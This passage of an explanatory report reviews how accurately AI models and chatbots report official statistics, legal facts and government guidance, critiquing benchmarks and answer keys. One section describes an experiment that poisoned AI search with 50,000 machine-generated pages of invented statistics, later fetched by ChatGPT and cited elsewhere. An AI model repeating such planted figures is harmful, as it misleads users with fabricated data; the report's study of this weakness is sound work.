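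A set of 2,500 stories is small for this purpose, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would appear in only about 25 of them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about training. In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, they compared data generated by 15 models with seven real surveys, including the US census, and found preliminary evidence that training on a specific domain can significantly improve realism.

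### Newer models and other yardsticks

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from the spring of 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several open models on the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs in many countries. It divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and asked the models how each group would answer four questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust in other people.

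Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was about 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models reproduced almost none of the pattern of which groups answer alike, with a median correlation of only about 0.06 between the survey and the model's version. This correlation was the weakest of the three parts of the overall score in 159 of the 164 combinations. The other two parts are accuracy and how widely the groups' answers differ. The survey covers attitudes, not official statistics, but Plečko and colleagues' results also suggest that models capture little about how groups differ.

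Individual answers are even harder to predict. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a simple rule based on demographics predicted 58.9% of answers in the General Social Survey. The best of four language models only matched it, and a standard statistical model reached 62.2%.

Other tests found that models get some broad contrasts right. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), two models correctly simulated Coloradans as healthier than Mississippians, though they slightly exaggerated the difference. Both greatly underestimated the shares of people with private health insurance and with no insurance. Errors can also run consistently in one direction. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compares 28,800 simulated answers to a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, with NHANES figures. The four models'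 scores were between 2.8 and 5.5 points too high in every group that the researchers could check. One possible reason is that writing about depression features depressed people more than people who are not depressed.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures how many people a researcher would have to sample to do as well as a model. This is more intuitive than a score out of 100, which doesn't tell a user how far to trust an answer. The paper filters NHANES and two commercial datasets by randomly chosen conditions to produce statistics that probably nobody had published, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol.

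On the health statistics, o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the average of five randomly sampled people in 74% of cases. It beat the average of ten people in 60% of cases, 20 people in 47% and 30 people in 38%. By that measure, it was about as accurate as a sample of between ten and 20 people. By average error, which a few large misses can dominate, most of the models that Renda and colleagues tested did no better than a sample of five, so a small survey would be more accurate by either measure.

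### Sampling error in the answer key

Most of the gold answers in these tests are estimates from samples. If a survey finds that 12% of a group has diabetes, the true share could be higher or lower, and the likely range depends on how many members of the group responded. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents.

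| Respondents in the group | Margin of error | Likely range for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.4 points | 5.6% to 18.4% |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 points | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 11.4% to 12.6% |

If a survey has 100 respondents, a model that answers 17% may be closer to the true population figure than the answer key is. A grader that allowed an error of 1% or 5% of the answer key's figure would still mark the model wrong.

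Adding conditions shrinks the groups quickly. Six age bands, two sexes, five racial groups, four levels of education and five income bands make 1,200 combinations. A survey of 60,000 people would have an average of 50 in each, and some combinations would have none. For the tasks with several conditions, Plečko and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model on the survey records instead of using simple counts. They used its predictions as the answer key, always predicting for people whose records it had not been trained on. This is a sensible way to handle small groups, but it makes the answer key the researchers' own estimate rather than an official figure. Two teams using different statistical models on the same survey would produce somewhat different keys.

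The sampling limit in their scoring is a sound way to account for part of the problem, because it does not require more precision from a model than the survey has. However, redrawing individual records can understate the error of a survey that first selects neighbourhoods and then questions several people in each, since neighbours tend to be similar.

Renda and colleagues discarded small groups and kept a statistic only if it differed from the overall average by more than its own standard error, to avoid testing differences that might be noise. This is a weak filter, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about a third of the time. Their published procedure also takes an unweighted average of the matching records. Surveys such as NHANES weight each participant by the number of people they represent, so an unweighted average describes the participants rather than all US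 adults.

Sampling error also limits how well any model could do in the World Values Survey test. With hundreds of groups, some differences between them reflect only who happened to be interviewed, and even a perfect description of the population wouldn't reproduce those. This probably explains some of the low correlation, but it alone is unlikely to produce a median as low as 0.06.

### What the records count

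A survey or administrative record can be accurate and still measure something different from what the test is meant to cover. The clearest case is the FBI tasks, which Plečko and colleagues describe as covering "crime rates by race and sex", although the data are arrests. Arrest records leave out every crime that did not lead to an arrest, and they reflect where police patrol and whom they stop.

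Suppose that men commit 80% of a certain offence, and that police make an arrest for 30% of men's offences and 20% of women's. Men then make up 24 of every 28 people arrested, or 86%. If a benchmark asks what share of these offences men committed but takes its answer from the FBI's arrest table, a model that correctly answers 80% will be marked wrong, and one that has learned the table will get full marks. The same distortion can affect figures by race, where misreading the figures does more harm. Replacing "committed" with "arrested for" in the question would make the arrest figure the right answer.

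Health surveys have a similar gap, because a telephone survey can count only the diabetes that people know about and report. NHANES adds physical examinations and laboratory tests, which can detect diabetes in people without a diagnosis. The benchmark uses both surveys for diabetes tasks. The tired woman at the start of this section wants to know whether she has undiagnosed diabetes, so the share of women who report a diagnosis is the wrong number for her. Her tiredness also makes her different from the average woman of her age and weight, and neither survey's figure would account for that unless the researchers had restricted it to tired women.

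Drug surveys depend on people admitting to illegal behaviour, so the recorded share of heroin users is probably too low. A model that gave a higher figure might be repeating a researcher's estimate corrected for under-reporting, but the benchmark would mark the answer wrong. Asking what share of people in a named survey "reported using" heroin would avoid this problem, but members of the public are less likely to phrase the question that way.

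### Letting the model analyse the survey

A model that can run code doesn't need to remember any of these shares, because it can calculate them from the survey's records. Mathematica, an American policy research firm, tested this in early 2026. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes 35 tasks based on the American Community Survey's public file of individual responses. Some tasks required an estimate about the population, and others required a causal estimate of how much one factor changes another. Each model worked both without data or code and with the data and the ability to write and run Python programs.

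The population tasks require survey weights, which are easy to forget. Suppose a file contains 100 homeowners who each represent 150 people and 100 renters who each represent 50. Homeowners make up half the records but 75% of the population. A program that counts rows will return 50% without an error message.

In a summary for Mathematica, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that models with code got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right. ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right but not every population estimate. The gap between the best and worst models on the descriptive tasks is less impressive than it looks, because there were fewer than 35 of these tasks and the gap amounts to six at most. Newer models are now available, so these scores are probably out of date.

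Without data or code, the models made errors that were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. Mathematica ran this test mainly to check for leakage. A model that gave the right estimates would probably have learned them in training, and its success with code would have been weaker evidence that it could do the analysis. The large errors suggest that the models had not memorised the answers.

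Mathematica computed its own gold answers, which have limits. The public file contains only part of the survey's responses, so a correct calculation from it can differ slightly from the Census Bureau's published table. The causal tasks have no official figure, so the answers depend on the method analysts choose and the factors they control for, and another defensible choice could give a different number. A perfect score on those tasks therefore means that ChatGPT 5.1 reproduced the analysts' results, not necessarily that it found the true effect.

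Poorly labelled variables and ambiguous documentation lowered accuracy for all the models. An agency could therefore help AI systems report its survey correctly by improving its codebook, whichever model people use.

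## The IMF's growth-table test: chatbots that can look the figure up

Chatbots can now report an official figure without remembering it, because they can search the web and read documents that users upload. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes economic data on nearly every country, tested ChatGPT on figures from one of its own reports. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) concluded in *StatGPT* that chatbots summarise text well but often give "dangerously 'reasonable'" figures that are wrong.

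The researchers entered the same request 25 times. They asked for the growth rates of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They wanted the output as a CSV file, a plain-text format that spreadsheets can open. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes the three ways they entered the request and the results.

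| How the researchers entered the request | Times | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

The paper appeared in March 2026, before OpenAI's current GPT-6 models, so the percentages describe an older ChatGPT.

### What the percentages count

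A "correct response" could mean a single correct figure or a correct row for one country, but not a whole correct table. Ten tables marked right or wrong can only give multiples of 10%, and five can only give multiples of 20%, but the results were 34%, 17% and 14%. Each table had 56 figures (seven countries and eight years), and counting single figures could produce all three results. Counting country rows could too, because 24 of 70 rows is 34%, 12 of 70 is 17% and 5 of 35 is 14%.

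If the researchers counted single figures, about two-thirds of ChatGPT's numbers were wrong even in the best of the three conditions. If they counted rows, one wrong year made a country's whole row wrong. A chatbot that got 87.5% of its figures right, with the mistakes scattered at random, would produce a perfect row of eight about 34% of the time (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34), and its tables would contain seven wrong figures on average.

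The gaps between the three conditions are weaker evidence than they look. ChatGPT can draw on its earlier replies within a conversation, so the ten requests made in one conversation are not independent trials. The five requests with the report loaded also shared a conversation. The report has several tables of growth rates, and if ChatGPT first read from the wrong one, it could have repeated the mistake four times. The 14% shows that having the right document is not enough, but it doesn't prove that loading the report makes the answers worse. The 17% is probably closest to what users experience, since most people ask for a table once.

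### Why the errors are hard to notice

Growth rates in rich countries fall within a narrow range. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) puts 2024 growth at 0.0% in Germany, 2.8% in the United States and between 0.3% and 1.3% in the other five G7 countries. Hardly anyone would question a figure of 0.8% for France, although the correct one is 1.1%.

In the same presentation's example about public debt, a simple prompt produced a figure of 117.1% of GDP. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* gave 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt, which subtracts the government's financial assets. The wrong number lies between the two right ones, so a reader with a rough idea of either might accept it. It is also 4.99% below the gross figure, so a grader with a 5% tolerance would mark it correct.

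Tebrake's biggest fear is that people will ignore the disclaimers on chatbots because the results are easy to get and look plausible. A wrong table has the same tidy format as a right one and usually contains some correct numbers, so a user who checks the American figure for 2024 and finds it correct learns very little about the other 55 figures.

### UK growth in 1973

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) shows that several tools made different mistakes on the same question. On 4 and 5 June 2025, two data scientists from the society, a British professional body, asked chatbots and search engines for the UK's GDP change "quarter by quarter" in 1973. They chose an old series because they expected only a few specialist websites to have it. They used figures from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) as the correct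 answers.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first try | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot, second try | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
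| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Llama without web access, first try | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama without web access, fourth try | −0.7% | 0.5% | −1.9% | 2.8% |

Claude found the right sources but gave no figures, and DuckDuckGo's search assistant declined to answer. ChatGPT refused when the testers asked a second time. Perplexity's answer showed the economy growing all year, although it shrank in the second half. It also gave different numbers every time.

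A data revision may explain some of the wrong answers. The testers found two ONS pages with different figures for what seemed to be the same measure, apparently because the ONS had revised the figures for the first two quarters of 1973 between 2018 and 2025. ChatGPT's answer differs from the current series only in those two quarters, by 0.1 points each, so ChatGPT may have used an older version.

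One of the two figures Google's summary gave for the fourth quarter, 3.7%, was probably growth over a year rather than over the quarter. Multiplying the four ONS changes together (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037) shows that GDP rose by 3.7% between the last quarter of 1972 and the last quarter of 1973. The testers' wording allows that reading, although most economists would take it to mean growth over the quarter.

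ChatGPT's near miss also shows that a percentage tolerance works poorly for growth rates. Its answers of 5.0% for the first quarter and 0.1% for the second are both 0.1 percentage points away from the ONS figures, but the relative error is 2% in the first case and 50% in the second. With a fixed margin in percentage points, both answers would pass or both would fail.

One question is too few to rank the products, and all of them have changed since June 2025. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, ran a larger test in 2026, with 100 questions about education and the workforce. It found critical accuracy problems in 17% of answers to general questions, 58% of answers about specific institutions and 79% of answers to requests for code. The first two results resemble those for American counties, where models also did much worse on exact local figures than on general knowledge.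 Errors in code may be the hardest for users to spot because the program still runs and prints a number, as it does when survey weights are forgotten.

### Answers that change from day to day

Copilot answered wrongly at first, then correctly when the testers asked again. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied this problem over a longer period in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance on civic matters.

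Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, including figures that had changed. There were also a handful of clear inconsistencies, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer to one question. Some questions concerned contested subjects such as voter identification and asylum support, so the findings do not measure accuracy on official statistics alone.

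Asking the same question every day is a demanding test. A chatbot with a 99% chance of being right each day has only about an even chance of answering one question correctly on all 70 days (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49), yet it would get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark that asks every question once. The weakness of Full Fact's design is its limited breadth, since one chatbot's 1,540 answers cover only 22 questions.

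An answer might change for several reasons. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so two people who ask at the same moment can get different numbers. Search results also change. In another trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. The company may also have replaced the model, or the statistical office may have revised the figure. An answer that changes because of a revision is correct, but a test that only rewards consistency would penalise it.

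Testers can separate these causes if they keep good records. Repeating a request several times within an hour shows how much of the variation is random. Keeping a record of the date, the model's name and the web pages the chatbot opened, with copies of those pages, helps to explain differences between days. The Market Research Society similarly advises users to save every answer and its references, because the chatbot may not give the same answer again.

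Asking twice is a useful but limited check. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong or out of date, but the user doesn't know which. Matching answers can also be wrong, because the chatbot may have read the same wrong page both times.

### Invented statistics in search results

Metehan Yesilyurt, a researcher at Peec AI, a company that tracks how often brands appear in AI answers, filled a website with false numbers to see what AI search tools would do with them. *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) explains that he bought a new web address in March 2026, named the site StateGlobe and used GPT-4.1 to generate 50,000 pages of statistics in one day for about $30. The pages contain only invented figures, covering marketing, social media, online shopping and web technology in 200 countries.

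Google indexed almost the whole site within a week but dropped most of it after two updates to its search engine. ChatGPT kept using the site. The program that opens web pages while ChatGPT is answering a user sent it about 72,000 requests in the 30 days before Yesilyurt's account of 7 October 2026. More than 330 other websites now link to StateGlobe, including those of Shopify, DHL and Bluehost.

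Some of the numbers have appeared in publications that readers would normally trust. *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (Yesilyurt, 2026) lists an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report from a Canadian community of influencers.

The 72,000 requests are weaker evidence than these publications. They show that ChatGPT opened the pages, but not that it repeated the numbers. Some may also come from marketing software that sends ChatGPT the same questions repeatedly, as Yesilyurt did for a few questions with Peec's product. The publications did print invented figures, though they could have found them through a chatbot, Google in the first weeks or another website.

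StateGlobe contains no official statistics, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT would choose an invented growth rate over the IMF's. Few official figures exist on content marketing in 200 countries, so a chatbot has few alternatives to an invented one. The risk is probably greatest for questions that sound as if they should have an official figure but don't, such as those about a national statistic the government stopped collecting. Companies that link to StateGlobe add to the problem, because a chatbot searching for confirmation can find their pages as apparent additional sources for the same number.

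A search benchmark should therefore record the source of each number as well as whether the number was right. A chatbot that copies the correct figure from an unreliable website passes a test that checks only the answer, but may get the next question wrong.

### How StatGPT handles a request

The IMF's remedy is to take the number out of the language model's hands. In its StatGPT system, the model turns the user's question into a query, which is a precise instruction to a database, and the statistical agency's own database returns the figure. The G7 request would go through these steps:

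1. The user types the question in ordinary language.
2. The language model works out which dataset, measure, countries and years the user wants. Here, it needs the *World Economic Outlook*, the annual percentage change in real GDP, the seven countries and the years 2018 to 2025.
3. The model writes these choices as a query in SDMX, a standard format that statistical agencies have used since the early 2000s to exchange data.
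4. StatGPT sends the query to the agency's server, which returns the 56 published figures in a structured file.
5. The language model uses the file to write the reply.

In the ordinary ChatGPT test, the chatbot could make errors when it searched for, read or remembered a number. StatGPT's fourth step is a database lookup, so the same query always returns the same number until the agency changes its data. The system doesn't search the web, so invented websites can't enter its answers. Tebrake's presentation also describes separate components for finding available datasets, explaining concepts and handling general questions, since many users start with a less specific request than the G7 one.

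Tebrake and colleagues promise users the exact published figures "every time". That is reasonable for the fourth step but not for the second, where the model has to request the right figure. The fifth step could also go wrong if the model rewrites the numbers instead of displaying the file.

There is little published evidence on how often StatGPT gets the whole sequence right. BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility* reports that more than 100 representatives of statistical organisations evaluated StatGPT 2.0 on eight datasets, but that number doesn't show how often it chose the right series. Writers for the Market Research Society had seen only demonstrations by July 2025, when StatGPT was not yet connected to the main British sources for local data. They thought the approach was sound in principle and wanted to test it on those sources.

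The best measurement so far of connecting AI models to an agency's data comes from the American pilot with federal databases, where one answer in twenty was still wrong with the official data attached.

### Google's Data Commons

Google tested a similar idea two years earlier. Its Data Commons project combines public statistics from the United Nations, census offices, health ministries and other bodies into one database, which held more than 250 billion data points in 2024. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connected this database to language models in two ways and tested both on 101 questions written by hand. The models are now very old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the kinds of failure are still informative.

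In the first method, the researchers trained Gemma, a family of open Google models, to write a short question next to every statistic in its answer. For example, if Gemma wrote that renewables supply a certain share of the world's energy, it also wrote a question asking for that share. Other software split the question into a topic, a place and details such as a ranking or a comparison. It matched the topic to the closest variable in the database, put the parts into a standard template and fetched a number. The user saw the database's number beside Gemma's.

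| | Smaller Gemma | Larger Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics with a database figure to compare | 366 | 114 |
| Database figure correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemma's own figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database figures were usually better than Gemma's, but about two in five were not what the user needed. Most of these were related statistics that the software returned instead of the right one, often because the database lacked the closest match. In about 7% of all cases, Gemma's question did not describe the statistic properly.

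Many questions got no answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the share that produced a response at 23% to 24%, though their own counts (366 figures from 793 questions, and 114 from 407) work out to 46% and 28%. By those counts, only about 27% of the smaller model's questions and 16% of the larger one's led to a correct figure. Data was missing most often because Data Commons did not hold the dataset. Its coverage was much sparser outside the United States, so figures were also harder to look up for the countries where models' recall is worst.

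The second method fetched whole tables from the database and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro with the user's question. About 99% of the statistics in the answers were accurate, compared with 39% for Gemini 1.5 Pro without the tables. However, only 24% to 29% of the answers used figures from the database.

For the second method, the evaluators checked each number against the table the system had retrieved, so the 99% shows that Gemini copied numbers faithfully, but not that the table was the right one for the question. The IMF's "every time" resembles this 99%. The 58% for the first method measures whether the figure was right for the question. In 2024, systems could already copy from a database almost perfectly, but choosing what to copy was still hard.

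Gemini's conclusions from the numbers were much less reliable than the numbers themselves. Depending on the version, 6% to 20% of the conclusions were wrong. For example, a list of the top five countries left one out. Another 4% to 22% of the conclusions had no support in the data. In one case, the model took a median age of 35 as evidence of a large population of young professionals and families.

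### The wrong series, unit or period

To find growth and inflation figures for the G7, a system that writes queries has to choose sources and measures, and any of these choices can be wrong. Tebrake's slides list 20 possible sources, including the IMF, the OECD, national statistical offices and commercial data companies, and 11 measures with similar names, including several price indexes for the United States alone.

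| Choice | Example | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Gross or net government debt | 123.256% or 97.594% of GDP |
| Unit | UK growth in late 1973, over a quarter or over a year | −0.4% or 3.7% |
| Period | The latest *World Economic Outlook* or an earlier issue | Different growth rates for the same year |

The first mistake can result from a single wrong character. The IMF's codes for gross and net debt as a share of GDP are GGXWDG_NGDP and GGXWDN_NGDP, and a query with either will run without an error.

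Better labelling would prevent many of these mistakes. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that gaps in metadata, the descriptions attached to a dataset, can lead a system to treat "inflation" as whichever price measure is easiest to find. Tebrake and colleagues want agencies to improve these descriptions and open their databases to automated queries. According to Conversable Economist, they also hope for a "Global Trusted Data Commons", a single index of official data that AI systems could search. Until then, they advise users to narrow a request in stages, from the general subject to one dataset and then to the numbers in it.

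An official number that answers the wrong query can mislead people more easily than an invented one, because a careful user who follows the link will find the same figure on the IMF's website. The user can catch the mistake only if the reply states the full name of the series, its unit and its period. A system like StatGPT can easily show this information because its query already contains it.

Queries would also help benchmark builders. A grader could compare the chatbot's query with the correct one and record whether it chose the wrong series, unit or period, instead of only marking the final number wrong. The benchmark could also store the correct query with the number and rerun it on the day of each test, so that the gold answer would change if the ONS revised its 1973 figure again.

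## Court records, statutes and government guidance

The official answer to many questions about government is a passage of text rather than a number. Examples include whether a court decision still stands, whether a state has a certain law and how to claim a benefit. Courts, legislatures and agencies publish a great deal of this text, but it is harder to use as a source of gold answers than a table of growth rates, because official lists of laws can have gaps, rules differ from place to place, and a rule can change without many people noticing.

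### Questions about court cases

Every published court decision comes with facts that are easy to check, such as the court, the judge and the outcome. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) used these facts to test four models. It sampled 5,000 decisions each from the US Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where most federal cases begin. For nine of its 14 question types, it checked the models' answers against case records compiled by academics, the Library of Congress and a commercial citation service. The models were probably trained on the opinions, since US court opinions are in the public domain, but probably not on the compiled records.

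The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023, and they answered from recall. The share of false answers across the nine question types ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The table gives GPT-4's error rates on seven of these types when the prompt included three worked examples.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
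| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the (majority) opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Give a quotation from the opinion | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| In what year did the Court overrule it? | 73% | not asked | not asked |

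Some of these rows measure very little. The question about the court included the case's citation, which identified the court in Supreme Court cases because only that court's decisions appear in *U.S. Reports*. The 13 appeals courts share one series and the 94 district courts share another, so the series alone doesn't identify the court. Whether a court affirmed or reversed has two possible answers, so an error rate of 45% to 50% is about what random guessing would produce.

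The results in the quotation row depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4's error rate on district court quotations was 0.1% without worked examples and 74% with them. The model is unlikely to have memorised thousands of obscure opinions, so without examples it probably declined to quote, which Dahl and colleagues count as a non-error. They describe abstentions as generally rare, but reporting correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately would have shown whether the model abstained here.

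The models did better on famous cases, especially the most-cited tenth of Supreme Court decisions. They also did better on cases from the 1950s and 1960s than on the oldest or newest ones. When they named the wrong author for an opinion, they tended to name the same few judges. Llama 2 named Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, far more often than he had written the opinion. These results fit the pattern in the tests of economic series and scholarly references, where models recalled best what people had written about most.

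Dahl and colleagues also asked models for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 1,000 decisions that it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 did so in only 3% of cases, but in a similar test about dissenting opinions it often avoided the false premise by denying that a real case or justice existed. A benchmark that asks only about overruled decisions would not detect whether a model accepts false premises.

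For the other five question types, such as the central legal principle that a case established, no database held a simple answer to check against. Dahl and colleagues instead asked the model each question twice, with some randomness in its choice of words, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two replies contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. On the central principle, GPT-4's replies contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district cases, with 100 cases at each level.

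The contradiction rate has been treated as a minimum for the rate of false answers. It is a minimum for the share of pairs that contain a false reply, but not for the share of single replies that are false, since only one reply in a contradictory pair has to be false. If each reply is independently false with probability e, both replies are true with probability (1 − e)². With a contradiction rate of 60%, that probability is at most 0.4, so e is at least 1 − √0.4, or about 37%.

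The method also misses mistakes that a model repeats. GPT-4's answers contradicted each other on only 8% of questions about what happened to a case after the Supreme Court ruled. The usual answer was that the litigation had ended with the ruling, which is wrong for the many cases that the Court sends back to a lower court.

The four models are long out of date, and a system connected to a legal database can now look up who wrote an opinion. But citations and statutes made up by AI tools still reach the courts. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 400 such cases worldwide, most of them involving general chatbots. The paper's own test covers statutes and systems that can search them.

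### Official lists with gaps

Some legal questions need a complete list as their answer. To answer "Which states let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business?", for example, a person has to search 50 legal codes. Governments often lack such lists even for their own laws. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Department of Justice tried to count federal crimes in 1982 and, after two years, could offer only a rough guess of 3,000. Two recent attempts to list the reports that Congress requires from federal agencies produced totals of 3,359 and 2,500.

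Surani and colleagues at Stanford University built a system called STARA to compile these lists. It first splits a legal code into passages of about 1,000 words, then adds the context needed to understand each one, such as definitions from distant sections or the opening words of a sentence that runs across several numbered items. A keyword filter narrows the code to a few thousand candidates, and a language model (Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters) checks whether each one fits the question.

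The team ran STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists. It reproduced most of the existing entries and added many more:

| Subject | New entries | Increase over the earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crimes | 514 | 35% |
| Reports that Congress requires | 5,365 | 370% |
| San Francisco city commissions | 34 | 30% |

A 370% increase to about 6,800 reports implies that the earlier list had about 1,450. If all the additions were correct, a grader using the earlier list as its answer key would have marked 79% of a flawless system's findings wrong. Some additions may be STARA's mistakes, so a person needs to read the statute behind each one.

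Each year, US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months reading state unemployment insurance laws and publish about 200 pages of tables comparing them. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) used these tables to build LaborBench, a benchmark of questions about whether a given state has a given provision. Afane and colleagues then tested STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 of its yes-or-no questions.

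| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Actual "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best retrieval system in the original test | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The paper's abstract gives 70%, not 66%, for the original retrieval system. Westlaw AI said "yes" far too often and Lexis+ AI far too rarely. Westlaw AI was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions.

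The last row is included because many of STARA's answers that looked like mistakes were correct. On programmes that support unemployed people who start businesses, STARA found nine of the ten states on the Labor Department's list and five others. Of those five, Maryland and Vermont had active programmes, while California and Washington had laws permitting one, which was enough to count under the department's own method. Minnesota runs an equivalent programme under another name, so whether it counts depends on how strictly the question is read.

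Nine percentage points of accuracy on 1,647 questions is about 150 answers. By that measure, the official compilation was wrong or incomplete on roughly one question in eleven, even though specialist lawyers had spent months on it. Most of the errors were omissions, as one would expect, because an attorney can support a "yes" with a single citation but needs a thorough search to support a "no".

The corrected 92% is probably somewhat too high. Afane and colleagues, some of whom also built STARA, looked for errors in the answer key mainly where STARA disagreed with it. If STARA and the Labor Department missed the same law, nobody would have noticed. They also left the commercial products' scores uncorrected for lack of resources, although Lexis+ AI had found two of the five extra states. If all of the roughly 150 corrections had favored the commercial products, Westlaw AI's score would have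 risen from 58% to about 67% and Lexis+ AI's from 64% to about 73%. STARA would still have scored highest, but by a smaller margin.

### Guidance on gov.uk

Most people read an agency's guidance about a statute rather than the statute itself, and in Britain nearly all of that guidance is on gov.uk. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used 2,781 gov.uk pages to create CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions with reference answers on subjects from benefits to childcare. A language model, Qwen 2.5, wrote the questions and answers. The researchers had it imitate the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit, and gave each question an imaginary asker with an age, an education level and an income. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs.

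Replies to such questions run to several sentences, so marking them simply right or wrong would lose a lot. The researchers used a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to break each gold answer and each reply into single claims, then to decide which of the reply's claims the gold answer supports. If the gold answer has K facts and the reply makes N claims, of which S have support, the score is:

- precision P = S / N
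- recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
- score = 2PR / (P + R)

If a reply makes 25 claims and ten of them match the ten facts in the gold answer, it has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.57. The other 15 claims lower the score because they aren't in the gold answer, even if they are true and appear on the same gov.uk page.

The researchers tested 11 models without web search. These are six of them:

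| Model | Mean score | Median score | Claims beyond the gold answer's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 |

Kimi K2 had the lowest average. ChatGPT 5.2's typical reply was nearly perfect, but a minority were very poor, which pulled its mean far below its median. Majithia and colleagues see this unpredictability as a barrier to using the models in public services, since a citizen can't tell the good replies from the poor ones. Models hardly ever declined to answer. The highest abstention rate was 1.4%, and the software that detected abstentions was wrong about 0.7% of the time.

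The scores look too generous. A gold answer averages about 500 characters, enough for perhaps ten facts. Claude 4.5 Haiku would then have made about 27 claims per reply, and a score of 0.87 would require those ten facts to support about 20 of them. Either Claude often repeated itself in different words or the small grading model accepted claims that the gold answer doesn't contain. Llama 3.1 8B also graded its own replies, and it finished ahead of ChatGPT 5.2, a far larger and newer model. The researchers compared a sample of the grading with human judgement and found close agreement, but that is hard to reconcile with the verbosity figures.

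Guidance on gov.uk changes constantly, and the researchers expect their gold answers to be out of date "almost immediately after release". To address this, they are developing software that periodically regenerates the questions and publishes the differences. Every question already includes the web address of its source page, so a tester could see what has changed.

### Food benefits in the United States

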